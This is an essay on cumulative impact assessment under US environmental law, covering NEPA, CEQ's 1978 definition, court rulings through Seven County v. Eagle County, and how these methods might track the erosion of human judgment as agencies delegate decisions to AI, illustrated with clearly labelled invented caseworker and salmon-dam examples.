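# Cumulative impact assessment in environmental law as a model for tracking the loss of human judgment to AI

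## Harms that build up from many small decisions

Cumulative impact assessment is the part of environmental law and practice that deals with harm from many sources at once. One factory's discharge may do little to a river, but several hundred discharges, each with a valid permit, can leave it without fish. Ordinary environmental impact assessment, in which a developer or an agency studies a project's likely effects before approval, began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, report that at least 180 countries now prescribe some form of it. They searched the national laws of 195 states and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113, but they warn that these provisions are unlikely to fulfil their potential without better implementation.

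Decisions that used to take a trained person's judgment are passing to AI systems in a similar way, one at a time. A benefits office automates one kind of claim, and a hospital automates the reading of one kind of scan. *Delegation* means handing a decision, or the part of it that takes judgment, to an AI system, including when a person signs off without judging the case themselves. Delegation might lead to a *loss of human judgment*, meaning a decline, across a society or a profession, in people's ability to make and check a class of decisions without AI. This can happen even if no single delegation causes it. It is an open question whether the methods environmental lawyers developed for rivers and habitats could help track this loss. The question matters because the best-known legal safeguard against automated decisions works on a different scale.

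### The limit of a right to human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions where a contract requires the automation, the person has explicitly consented, or a statute authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own view and contest the result. In the third, the statute itself must contain suitable safeguards.

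Suppose a system refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit and she asks for a human review. An official goes through the evidence in her file and either confirms the refusal or reverses it. This can correct a bad decision, but the official needs only her file to do it. Whether her refusal was correct doesn't depend on how many other kinds of claim the office has automated, or how many of its staff could still decide one unaided. Staff may therefore go on losing their skill whether the official reverses the refusal or rightly confirms it. An office could in principle get every case right and still end up with no staff who know how to decide a claim themselves.

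The remedy also needs an official who can still judge the case without the system's help. Article 22 relies on such officials but does not require anyone to make sure that enough of them stay in practice. It also covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it may not apply when an official adds a signature, depending on how much the official contributed. This form of delegation is common and perhaps the hardest to notice.

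### Accumulative harm and the tyranny of small decisions

The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this kind of harm "accumulative harm" in *Harm to Others* (1984), his study of which harms justify a criminal prohibition. As Kernohan reports the definition in *Rights against Polluters*, accumulative harm occurs when many people's actions together harm someone, though no one person's action would have been enough to cause the harm. The standard example is car exhaust, which can make a city's air unhealthy even though no single car emits enough to hurt anybody.

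Kernohan goes on to argue that rights are the wrong tool for such cases. He thinks the language of rights works well enough for a single polluter but fails for pollution that is both public and accumulative. He argues that it fails on both main philosophical accounts of what a right is, the "will" theory, on which a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, and the "interest" theory, on which a right protects some interest of the holder's. He concludes that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests rather than rest their case on rights. A right is normally a claim against somebody, and in these cases nobody's conduct was sufficient to cause the harm. The same difficulty faces a claimant who wants to object to the loss of human judgment in general, a kind of harm close to what the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha calls societal harm from AI. The claimant can object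 to what one office did with one file, but has no one to bring a claim against for the wider loss.

It is also hard to say who is responsible for such harms. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the results are bad if enough people do a certain thing, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference. These cases are awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because each act taken alone looks innocent. Kagan replies, roughly, that if many small contributions together cause harm, then at some point in the series one of them must trigger it.

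The economist Alfred Kahn described this problem in markets in his essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), which starts with the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was slow and uncomfortable but was the only reliable way into town in all seasons. People went by car, bus or plane when they could, so the railway ran short of revenue and ended the service in May 1959, to the dismay of those same people. Each traveller had only been choosing how to make one trip, but the railway added up those choices to decide whether to run trains at all. Kahn argued that such a sum can misrepresent what people want, because a hundred consumers who each pick an option would not necessarily have voted for the combined result. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which people get to choose.

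As a test, Kahn also proposed asking each resident how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges would have totaled more than people actually spent on fares, the market failed to that extent. The test is hypothetical and Kahn could run it only on himself, so the Ithaca story illustrates a mechanism more than it proves that this closure was a mistake.

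Still, one detail of the railway example applies rather well to delegation. Cars, buses and planes took the traffic on good days and left the train to cope with the bad ones. Passengers valued the railway largely as a reserve, so it earned little on the days when they didn't need it. Human judgment may be in the same position once AI systems handle the routine cases. Each office would like competent people to be available somewhere when the system fails, but no office pays to maintain that reserve when it automates one more kind of case.

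Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared without anyone planning it. Landowners and local officials converted hundreds of small tracts, which together amounted to a major decision about wetlands that no one had ever put to the public or to a higher authority. In the Florida Everglades, drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami were added one at a time. Together they cut the flow of surface water into the national park and made its fires hotter, though no one chose either result. Odum thinks the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. He cites no survey for this, and it is the weakest step in the argument, but his main claim, that nobody asked the public, doesn't depend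 on it.

Odum proposed strengthening the upper levels of government, where someone could consider the large question directly. He was not hopeful, because such bodies get tangled in their own procedures and leave decisions to the lower levels by default, and politicians find it much easier to rule on one tract of land than to set policy for a whole coast.

### A thousand caseworkers: an invented example

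This example is invented, and its figures are chosen for easy arithmetic. A state runs twenty benefit programmes that share 1,000 caseworkers, who decide 500,000 cases a year, or 500 each. The programmes adopt AI systems one after another, and each system takes over 22,500 cases a year, which is 4.5% of the original caseload. The state requires a full review only when a system has a "significant" effect on the caseload, and it sets that threshold at 5%. Every programme therefore does a short assessment, reports 4.5% and goes ahead. In this example, a caseworker must decide at least 150 cases a year to stay competent.

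Each system takes 22.5 cases of practice a year from every caseworker. After fifteen systems, each caseworker has 162.5 cases left. The sixteenth reduces this to 140, which leaves the entire workforce with less practice than it needs. Every assessment was still correct, since the sixteenth system took 4.5%, just as the first did. In Kagan's terms, the sixteenth system is the act that triggers the harm, but it would be odd to blame its designers for the whole loss when the other fifteen had already used up nearly all the spare practice.

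The state might instead cut jobs as the caseload shrinks, so that each remaining caseworker still decides 500 cases a year. After the sixteenth system, 280 of the 1,000 caseworkers would be left, all well practiced. An assessor would detect the loss of 720 competent caseworkers by counting them, but not by measuring cases per caseworker, which would stay the same.

| AI systems in use | Cases left for people | No job cuts: cases per caseworker | No job cuts: competent caseworkers | Job cuts: competent caseworkers (500 cases each) |
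|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 275,000 | 275 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 15 | 162,500 | 162.5 | 1,000 | 325 |
| 16 | 140,000 | 140 | 0 | 280 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The zeros come from treating 150 as a sharp limit and dividing the cases evenly. Real skill would fade more gradually, and at different speeds in different people. But job cuts still change the pattern of loss. Without them, the number of competent people holds steady and then collapses, whereas with them it falls by 45 with every system.

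In environmental assessment, the *valued component* is what an assessment sets out to protect, in this case the caseworkers' ability to decide and check benefit cases without AI. Assessors can't measure that ability directly from a spreadsheet, so they need an *indicator*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Two possible indicators are cases per caseworker and the number of competent caseworkers. If the state cuts jobs, the choice of indicator determines whether the assessor reports a severe loss or none.

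The *baseline* is the condition against which an assessor measures change, here 500 cases each or 1,000 competent people before the first system arrived. A manager who joins after the tenth system and takes 275 cases as normal will see the drop to 140 as a loss of about half, although 140 is 72% below the original figure. The short assessments would also have changed if each programme had compared its system with the caseload at the time instead of the original one. The fourth system would then have come out at 5.2% and gone to full review.

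The *threshold* is the level of the indicator beyond which the combined harm counts as unacceptable or hard to reverse, here 150 cases a year. The 5% line, which is easy to confuse with the threshold, measures how much one system adds, regardless of how much practice the caseworkers have left.

The twenty systems together have a *cumulative effect*, which is the combined effect of one action and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. This wording follows a pattern that US regulators set under NEPA. The definition that Nelson and Shirley treat as representative also includes synergistic effects, where impacts interact and their combined effect is greater than their sum. The caseworker example has no synergistic effects, but it easily could. If the systems took all the simple claims first, a beginner would have no simple claims to learn on, and the remaining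 cases would be less useful as training than their number suggests.

A *cumulative assessment* starts from the thing at risk, rather than from one project, and adds up everything acting on it. In practice, the law often requires only a cumulative chapter in the assessment of a single project. Even then, Nelson and Shirley point out, assessors have to identify who else is affecting the same river or species, look further back and further ahead in time, and ask whether minor effects are significant together. They also note that courts have treated a fairly small extra impact as cumulatively significant where the environment was already in poor condition. Under that approach, the sixteenth system would get a full review even though the first did not.

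A right to human review could help caseworkers keep their skill. After sixteen systems, machines decide 360,000 cases a year. If 10,000 of those claimants, a little under 3%, asked for a review, and caseworkers decided each of those cases afresh, average practice would rise back to 150. But the number of reviews depends on how many people complain, and nobody sets that number to keep caseworkers competent.

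### Nelson's four functions

In *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (2025), Rebecca Nelson, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, sets out what a state needs in order to notice cumulative environmental harm in time and act on it. She draws on cognitive science, economics, public administration and several other fields to establish why such harm is hard to deal with. From these difficulties she derives four functions that laws must together perform: conceptualization, information, regulatory intervention and coordination. These functions can be used to compare very different regimes and identify what each one lacks. They don't show which regimes succeed, because Nelson derives them from known obstacles rather than measured results. She also says that formal rules are unlikely to be the whole solution.

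Conceptualization is the first and central step in Nelson's scheme. Somebody has to state what the law is protecting (the "matter of concern", in Nelson's terms), within what boundaries, and what condition of it would be unacceptable. Science can inform these choices but cannot make them. The change that people will accept in a desert oasis may depend on whether they value it as cultural heritage or as the habitat of an endangered fish. Likewise, 280 competent caseworkers might be plenty if the state wants them as an emergency reserve, but far too few if it wants them to check a good share of the machines' decisions. Nelson adds that different bodies must settle on the same conception, or compatible ones. If one programme defines competence as speed and another as success on appeal, no one can add their findings together.

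Information is the function people most readily associate with assessment, and Nelson mostly describes how it fails. Even experts have difficulty seeing slow change. Younger people take the degraded state as normal and older ones forget what came before. Researchers call this shifting baseline syndrome and have documented it among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania. Only long runs of comparable data correct for it, and collecting them is a low political priority. Agencies of the same government record data in incompatible ways, and often no institution is responsible for combining the records. Even a total, such as the volume of water that users take from a river system, means little until someone compares it with what the river can withstand, because an amount that is trivial for a large river can be catastrophic for a small desert stream. In the example, all twenty programmes hold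 accurate figures on their own systems, but no office has the figure of 162.5.

Knowing about a harm is also of no use unless somebody has the power to act, so regulatory intervention is a separate function. Nelson (2025) suggests in a companion chapter of *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems* that the clearest legal expression of the cumulative idea is a limit on the total, such as a maximum volume of water that all users together may take from a river. Such limits can also cover the many threats that are too small to trigger a project assessment. The caseworkers' 150 cases would translate into a cap of 350,000 automated cases a year. Shared equally among twenty programmes, that is 3.5% each, so a threshold of 3.5% would have kept the total within the cap, while the 5% threshold did not. But the state could have known this only if it had expected twenty systems before it approved the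 first. A *strategic assessment* is meant to provide that foresight by examining a plan, programme or policy before the individual projects under it are proposed. Nelson reports that governments use strategic assessments comparatively rarely, and that critics say they sometimes have little influence on decisions.

A cap also means someone must decide who has to give way. Those running the sixteenth programme will say it is no worse than the others, and those running the first fifteen will say they acted on settled permission. Nelson finds no single right answer in ethics or economics. She finds many reasons why people put off the question: small familiar acts do not feel dangerous, each contributor suspects that holding back would change nothing, and officials who have taken one protective step tend to worry less and stop there.

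Coordination, the last of the four functions, covers dealings among governments and between governments and the people who cause or suffer the harm. The other three depend on it, and Nelson argues that it is unlikely to arise on its own. Research on shared resources finds that users manage them well by themselves when the group is fairly small and homogeneous and the boundaries are clear, whereas cumulative problems tend to involve many dissimilar contributors who may not know of each other. In the caseworker example, people still have 140,000 cases to decide after the sixteenth system. Split evenly among 1,000 caseworkers, that is 140 each, too few to keep any of them competent. Assigning the cases to only 933 of them would give each the 150 needed. This fix is simple, but no single programme can make it, because all twenty share the caseworkers.

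## Cumulative-effects review under the US National Environmental Policy Act

For most of the years between 1978 and 2025, federal agencies had a legal duty to consider combined harm before approving a project. The duty came from a regulation more than from NEPA itself. The Act requires a "detailed statement" on any major federal action that would significantly affect the quality of the human environment, and it created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an office under the president, to advise on how to carry this out. CEQ had already warned in its 1970 interim guidelines, quoted in its *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), that the effects of many federal decisions could be "individually limited but cumulatively considerable". In 1978 it defined cumulative impact in regulations that bound every federal agency.

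### The 1978 definition

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines *Cumulative impact* in section 1508.7 of title 40, using wording that had by then been in place for 32 years. An agency had to add the "incremental impact" of its own action to the effects of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions on the same environment, "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" was responsible for them. A second sentence repeated the 1970 guidelines' point that minor actions can be significant together.

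The "regardless" clause was the main reason the definition covered so much. When the Forest Service was preparing a timber sale, it had to count logging on neighboring private land and a road the county planned to build, although it controlled neither. NEPA covers only effects tied to the physical environment, so it would not have applied to the caseworkers in the invented example. But under a rule with the same clause, the designers of the sixteenth system would have had to count the effects of the fifteen before it and any others they could foresee, as well as their own 4.5%.

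Even so, the duty arose only when an agency had a proposal to decide, and the agency usually met it in one part of a document about that proposal. The document was either an environmental impact statement, which is a long study with a good deal of public involvement, or an environmental assessment, which is a shorter study to find out whether the effects are significant enough to need a statement. The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 1997 that agencies wrote about 45,000 assessments in a typical year and only 450 statements. It warned that assessments, which made up about 99% of these documents, tend to underestimate cumulative effects because they concentrate on whether the effects are significant.

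### The eleven steps of the 1997 handbook

For nearly two decades, agencies had a definition but no official account of how to apply it. Courts affirmed the duty but said little about method, and agencies kept facing expensive litigation over how wide a study had to be. CEQ's 1997 handbook was meant to help them, though it was not binding and CEQ did not call it formal guidance. CEQ considered the main difficulty to be where to draw a study's boundaries in space and time. A study becomes unmanageable if they are too wide and misses the harm if they are too narrow.

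The handbook's table lists eleven steps, though the summary at the front refers to ten. Suppose the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams, receives an application for a sixth dam on a river with a salmon run. The river and its figures are invented, but the handbook's typical cases include dams that together block fish in one river basin.

1. Identify the cumulative issues that matter and set the goals of the assessment. FERC decides to ask whether enough salmon can still reach their spawning grounds. It leaves out effects that have no bearing on the decision, since CEQ wanted analysts to "count what counts".
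2. Set the geographic scope. The study covers the whole river basin, because salmon do not keep to the dam site or to county lines.
3. Set the time frame. It runs back to before the first dam and forward for as long as the effects last, which may be longer than the new dam does.
4. Identify the other actions that affect the resource. These include the five existing dams, farms that draw water from the river and any pending applications.
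5. Describe how the resource responds to change and how much stress it can withstand. Biologists estimate that 55% of the salmon must get through for the run to sustain itself.
6. Describe the stresses and relate them to regulatory thresholds. Each dam lets 90% of the salmon past, and each reservoir warms the water a little closer to the legal limit.
7. Define a baseline condition. FERC uses the run as it was before anyone dammed the river.
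8. Identify the important links of cause and effect between human activities and the resource. Here the analysts separate the salmon that fail to get past the dams from those that die for other reasons.
9. Determine how large and how significant the cumulative effects are. With five dams, 59% of the salmon get through. A sixth would reduce this to 53%, which is below what the run needs.
10. Modify the project or add alternatives so as to avoid, reduce or mitigate the harm. A better fish passage at the new dam, one that let 94% of the salmon past, would keep the total just above 55%.
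11. Monitor the effects of whatever the agency chooses and adapt its management. The predictions will be partly wrong, and CEQ thought this more likely with cumulative effects than with others.

A study of the sixth dam alone would have reported that it stops a tenth of the salmon that reach it, the same share as the first dam.

The handbook uses "baseline" in two ways, and an agency can go wrong by choosing the easier one, the "no-action alternative". This is the future in which the agency approves nothing, and the handbook calls for comparing each option with it. On the invented river, that future already includes five dams, so the comparison shows a fall from 59% to 53% and leaves out the 41% that the river has already lost. The other baseline, in Step 7, is the condition of the resource itself, and CEQ says that the history of the resource is usually critical in setting this baseline.

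Thresholds are even harder to determine, and CEQ admits that it is often difficult to find the level of stress beyond which a resource degrades. Where no definite threshold exists, it tells analysts to compare the total effect with national, regional, state or community goals, which officials, project sponsors, campaign groups and the public should work out together. This is a sensible fallback, but it turns a scientific question into a political one in the middle of a technical document. Answering it again requires Nelson's first function, deciding what condition of a thing would be unacceptable, which the analyst has no authority to do.

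The combined effect of several sources can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. When farms, households and factories all pump from one aquifer, an analyst can add up their withdrawals. But if one plant discharges nutrients into a river and another discharges warm water, the two can feed an algal bloom that removes more oxygen than the discharges would have removed separately. Other effects partly cancel each other.

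The handbook gives good guidance on what to study but much less on who should do it. CEQ cites a finding that decisions by more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Each agency that follows the eleven steps must collect information from the others, and none of them is responsible for the delta as a whole. CEQ told practitioners that the goal was a better decision rather than a perfect analysis.

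### How the courts enforced the duty

According to *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, agencies have won all 18 NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has heard. The lower courts enforced the duty to consider cumulative effects, though they often relied on a passage from one of the government's victories, *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Interior Department to prepare one impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Court refused to require one because nobody had proposed a plan for the region, only separate projects in particular places.

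The Court added, however, that when several proposals that will have a "cumulative or synergistic environmental impact upon a region" are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their consequences together (quoted in Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). The duty in *Kleppe* was limited to proposals pending before the same agency, so it didn't cover a trend that no one had proposed. Two years later, CEQ's definition went further by including past actions, foreseeable future actions and actions by other people.

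In *Fritiofson v. Alexander* (1985), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit turned the definition into a checklist. A meaningful study had to identify the area the project would affect, the project's expected impacts there, other past, proposed and foreseeable actions in that area, the impacts of those actions, and the overall impact if all these impacts accumulated. The handbook's eleven steps largely expand this list and add the capacity of the resource, alternatives and monitoring.

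In *Klamath-Siskiyou Wildlands Center v. Bureau of Land Management* (2004), the Ninth Circuit rejected the federal agency's assessments of planned timber sales in the Little Butte Creek watershed in southwestern Oregon. The assessments included the number of acres to be logged. The court held that this total was necessary but not sufficient, because it did not describe what the logging would do to the watershed or how the effects of successive sales might combine. The court gave the example of sediment in a creek. A little may do salmon no harm, but small amounts from many places can add up until even a marginal increase leaves no salmon alive.

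The same distinction applies fairly directly to delegation. A register of every AI system in a government's offices would be the equivalent of the acreage figure. It would show how many systems there were, and perhaps how many cases they decided, but not whether the staff could still decide a case themselves.

Two appeals courts enforced the duty in 2025, shortly before the Supreme Court changed the legal context. Danko and colleagues summarise both rulings. In one case, the Forest Service had planned to thin and restore a large area of forest in Washington State. After a fire burned part of it in 2021, the agency moved the burned part into a second project, which shrank the original by 69%. It then approved the original project without studying the combined effects of the two. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the second project was reasonably foreseeable and that the agency had to analyse it.

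In the other case, from Colorado, the Forest Service wanted to open new grazing land for domestic sheep near herds of wild bighorns, which can catch deadly infections from domestic sheep and carry them to other herds. The agency's model predicted a high risk of contact, but the agency downgraded it to moderate because of local factors. The Tenth Circuit rejected this, and it also faulted the agency for looking closely at only the three nearest herds. The agency acknowledged in its assessment that other herds existed but did not address the cumulative impacts on them, so it left out the harm that infection could do by spreading beyond the nearest herds.

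### Why agencies could not split a project

A developer or agency that expects trouble from one large review may try to avoid it by dividing the project into small pieces and reviewing each separately, which lawyers call segmentation. CEQ's regulations barred this by requiring agencies to study "connected actions" in the same document. In the handbook's example, an airport that extends a runway to serve more passengers must also study the larger terminal and new access roads they will need. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) faulted FERC for reviewing one gas pipeline upgrade separately from three connected upgrades.

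Courts often ask whether a piece of a project has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building even if the other pieces never were. Half a bridge fails this test. The rule against segmentation therefore applies only when somebody has divided a single project, not when the decisions were separate from the start. In the caseworker example, each of the twenty benefit programmes had its own reasons to buy its own system, so every system would have passed the test. Odum's marshes were also lost through separate decisions. Only the duty to study cumulative effects addressed decisions like these, and the rule against segmentation can't fill the gap left when that duty was later removed.

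### Why the duty stops at disclosure

An agency that finds serious cumulative harm may still approve the project. The leading case is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. The Forest Service had studied the resort's effects, including those on the valley's air and mule deer. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency also needed a fully developed plan to mitigate the damage. The Supreme Court reversed, writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An impact statement had to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but NEPA did not require the agency to adopt a mitigation plan or to put the environment first.

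NEPA would therefore allow FERC to find that the sixth dam on the invented river would end the salmon run, publish that finding and license the dam anyway. Another statute, such as the Endangered Species Act, might stop the dam. In Nelson's terms, NEPA supplies information and leaves regulatory intervention to other laws. Publication can still have some effect, because it gives opponents evidence and may embarrass an agency into choosing a better design. But a duty to disclose harm doesn't cap the total, so an agency could accurately disclose each of a hundred small losses and permit them all.

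### How well agencies did the work

The best early count comes from McCold and Holman (1995), whose results the Council on Environmental Quality printed in its handbook. They read 89 environmental assessments that agencies had announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, during the first half of 1992, fourteen years after the definition became binding. Only 35 (39%) mentioned cumulative effects. Of those 35, 22 discussed the effects, and 18, about a fifth of the full sample, contained some analysis of their own. Several of the rest declared, without evidence, that there were no cumulative impacts.

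The count is generous because it includes any assessment that dealt with the subject, whether or not its predictions came true. Full impact statements had failures too. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported complaints from state coastal officials. They said the statement for one highway project had overlooked how much new development the road would attract. They estimated that this growth would have exceeded the state's planning limits by 100%.

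Burris and Canter reached a similar verdict in their 1997 paper, *Cumulative Impacts Are Not Properly Addressed in Environmental Assessments*. Both studies cover practice from before the handbook, so neither can show whether the handbook helped. Practice reportedly improved somewhat afterwards.

Duinker and Greig (2006) doubted that better guidance would ever be enough. *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* argued that assessing cumulative effects within single-project reviews was not working and that continuing might do more harm than good. Duinker and Greig wrote that project reviews exist to get projects approved, and that analysts knew too little about ecological thresholds and handled future development badly. They proposed assessing whole regions instead. Their argument rests on professional experience, not a count, and Canadian law differs from American law, but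 it fits the American numbers. If most assessments did not even mention cumulative effects, the lack of a list of steps was probably not the problem.

### Repeal, restoration and removal

The definition survived for 42 years and then changed status three times in less than five.

| Date | What happened | 1978 concept in CEQ's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1978 | CEQ issues its NEPA regulations | Yes |
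| July 2020 | CEQ, under President Trump, repeals the definition | No |
| April 2022 | CEQ, under President Biden, restores it with the "regardless" clause | Yes |
| May 2024 | A second set of revisions keeps the clause | Yes |
| February 2025 | CEQ removes all its NEPA regulations by an interim rule, effective 11 April | No |
| 8 January 2026 | A final rule adopts the interim rule without changes | No |

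The 2020 rule stated that "Cumulative impact, defined in 40 CFR 1508.7 (1978), is repealed" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). It also narrowed the effects that agencies had to consider. Agencies were generally to leave out effects that were remote in time or place or that came at the end of a long causal chain. An effect no longer counted merely because it would not have happened without the agency's action, and it did not count if the agency lacked the authority to prevent it. The Supreme Court adopted much the same limits in 2025.

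The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) justified the 2025 removal on a different ground. It argued mainly that it had no power to make binding rules on any aspect of NEPA, rather than that cumulative analysis was a bad idea. President Carter had directed CEQ to issue regulations in a 1977 executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. CEQ then concluded that the Act itself only allows it to advise other agencies, as its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains. It kept that position after receiving about 108,385 submissions on the interim rule, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were unique comments.

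CEQ did, however, address cumulative effects in a February 2025 memorandum to agencies. It told them to analyse "reasonably foreseeable effects" and noted, correctly, that the relevant section of NEPA "does not employ the term 'cumulative effects'". The missing term doesn't settle much, because a combined effect can be foreseeable. The memorandum removed the instruction to look for such effects without showing that the Act excludes them.

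Each agency now writes its own procedures. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, published a final rule on 24 February 2026 that rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations. The rule removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. The department moved its remaining policies into a handbook, which it can change more easily than a regulation.

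By 17 August 2026, most of the agencies that had issued new rules were following a template from CEQ, according to *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*, a tracker from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The new procedures limit the scope and types of effects that agencies must analyse, and bar agencies from conducting new research to complete a review. The ban on new research could matter as much as the loss of the definition. Often no one has measured the capacity of a fish stock or the combined load on a river, because no single project required it, and the ban prevents agencies from doing so during a review.

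Congress has changed the treatment of cumulative effects less than the president has. It amended NEPA in 2023, mainly to shorten reviews. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have let developers pay for a review that courts could not examine. Kranz and Perls report that a Senate committee dropped that protection from its revised text the following month.

### Seven County v. Eagle County

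The Supreme Court's decision of 29 May 2025 came between CEQ's interim rule and its final one. A group of seven Utah counties and a railway company wanted to build 88 miles of track linking the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national rail network, so that trains could carry the basin's waxy crude oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, produced more than 3,600 pages of environmental study and approved the line. The Board mentioned the extra drilling and refining the line would lead to but did not analyse them in detail.

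Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in 2023. The court reasoned that the Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its benefits, and that the whole purpose of this railway was to increase oil production. Because the Board could therefore prevent the effects of drilling and refining, the court held that it had to study them.

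All eight justices who took part in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's docket page for the case. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, which five of them supported, rests on two main ideas, one of which is deference to the agency. Kavanaugh wrote that how far a study should reach and how detailed it should be are largely questions of fact and judgment, and that a court should accept the agency's answer if it falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

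The other idea is that an agency must study only the effects of the project in front of it, including distant ones such as run-off that kills fish many miles downstream. It need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if it can foresee them. Kavanaugh drew on accident law, which holds people liable only for harm closely enough connected to their actions. A separate project, he wrote, "breaks the chain of proximate causation". He added that an agency is not the legal cause of an effect it has no authority to prevent. The Board does not regulate oil wells or refineries, so it did not have to study their effects.

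Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result for a simpler reason. In her view, the law did not allow the Board to reject the railway because of what its trains would carry. Information about drilling and refining therefore could not have changed the Board's decision, so NEPA did not require it.

Paterson (2026), who teaches environmental planning at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that the ruling also ended the duty to study cumulative effects in substance, although the Court never admitted it. In his account, agencies used to ask whether an effect was foreseeable, and now they ask whether they regulate the activity that produces it. The new test is incompatible with a duty to count other people's actions "regardless of what agency" takes them. He fears that agencies will no longer need to split up projects to avoid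 a full study, because the limits of their own authority will have the same effect.

*One Year After Seven County* (2026), an alert from WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, is more cautious. It states that the decision "did not specifically address" how agencies should treat cumulative effects and left agencies and lower courts to work that out case by case.

The law firm is right about what the Court decided. The Utah case was about what a railway sets in motion, so it makes sense to ask whether the railway is close enough to the result to count as its cause. A cumulative review doesn't depend on that causal link. The agency starts from the burden other people already place on a river or a neighbourhood, and asks what one more addition will do. It doesn't have to prove that its own project caused a refinery before asking how much more smoke the refinery's neighbours can take.

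But the Court's language is broader than the facts of the case, which supports Paterson's view, because studying a cumulative effect requires looking at separate projects. Kranz and Perls note that the opinion stresses NEPA's "textual emphasis" on the "proposed project", which suggests to them that cumulative analysis could fall outside the Act where no regulation requires it. The Tenth Circuit soon applied the broad reading in a case about wild horses, holding that an agency need not evaluate the effects of a separate project, such as a possible future one or one in a different place.

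Paterson's contrast between the ruling and *Robertson* is persuasive, since the Forest Service had to discuss the harm outside the national forest even though it could not remedy that harm itself. His use of the Keystone XL oil pipeline is less convincing. In 2018 a federal judge ordered the State Department to study that pipeline's greenhouse gases together with those of another, the Alberta Clipper. Paterson thinks the new test would have ruled out this combined study because the department regulated only one of the two pipelines, but the Alberta Clipper also crossed the Canadian border and needed the department's permit.

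His main text also attributes the 1978 definition to the 2020 regulations, which repealed it, as his footnote 29 records. The mistake makes the duty look more continuous than it was, because CEQ had already withdrawn it once, for almost two years, before the Court addressed it.

The majority also assumed that other agencies would study the drilling and refining when those projects came up for approval. Kranz and Perls object that the Court offered no evidence for this and that more projects may escape review altogether as agencies narrow their rules. Even if every agency studied its own part, none would have to add the parts together, which the 1978 definition had required of whichever agency was making the next decision.

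### The record since the ruling

Agencies quickly relied on the decision. Within days the Interior Department approved the expansion of a Montana coal mine and stated that it did not have to analyse the burning of the coal, over which it had no control. It said its study contained "significantly more analysis than is required under NEPA".

The courts have mostly agreed with the agencies. Danko and colleagues list thirteen federal appeals decided in 2025 after *Seven County* and exclude one from their statistics because the majority did not rule on NEPA. Of the other twelve, agencies won eleven outright and one in part. Over the whole year, agencies won 22 of the 31 appeals the paper counts, lost 3 and had mixed results in 6, so they won 11 of 19 before the ruling. Twelve cases are too few to prove that the ruling caused the change, and they differ in subject. FERC, for instance, won all eight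 of its appeals that year, some before the ruling and some after.

The results are more informative when cumulative-effects claims are separated from the others. Agencies lost twice over cumulative effects, in the Washington forest and Colorado sheep cases, both before *Seven County*. Their one partial loss afterwards was about alternatives, and in that case the Ninth Circuit accepted the Bureau of Land Management's estimate of greenhouse gas emissions, which included foreseeable future development. Challengers who alleged segmentation lost all four of their appeals in 2025. In one, the court let FERC leave some replacement compressors out of its review of a pipeline expansion because FERC could reasonably treat them as a separate project.

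WilmerHale reviewed dozens of decisions, including those of trial courts, and found that agencies had won more than 80%, but it still calls cumulative impacts a "potential vulnerability". Agencies have lost on this point even since the ruling, typically when they ignored an obviously adjacent project or skipped the analysis. These losses are better evidence against Paterson's strongest claim than any reading of the opinion, because agencies could not still lose cases over a duty that the Supreme Court had abolished.

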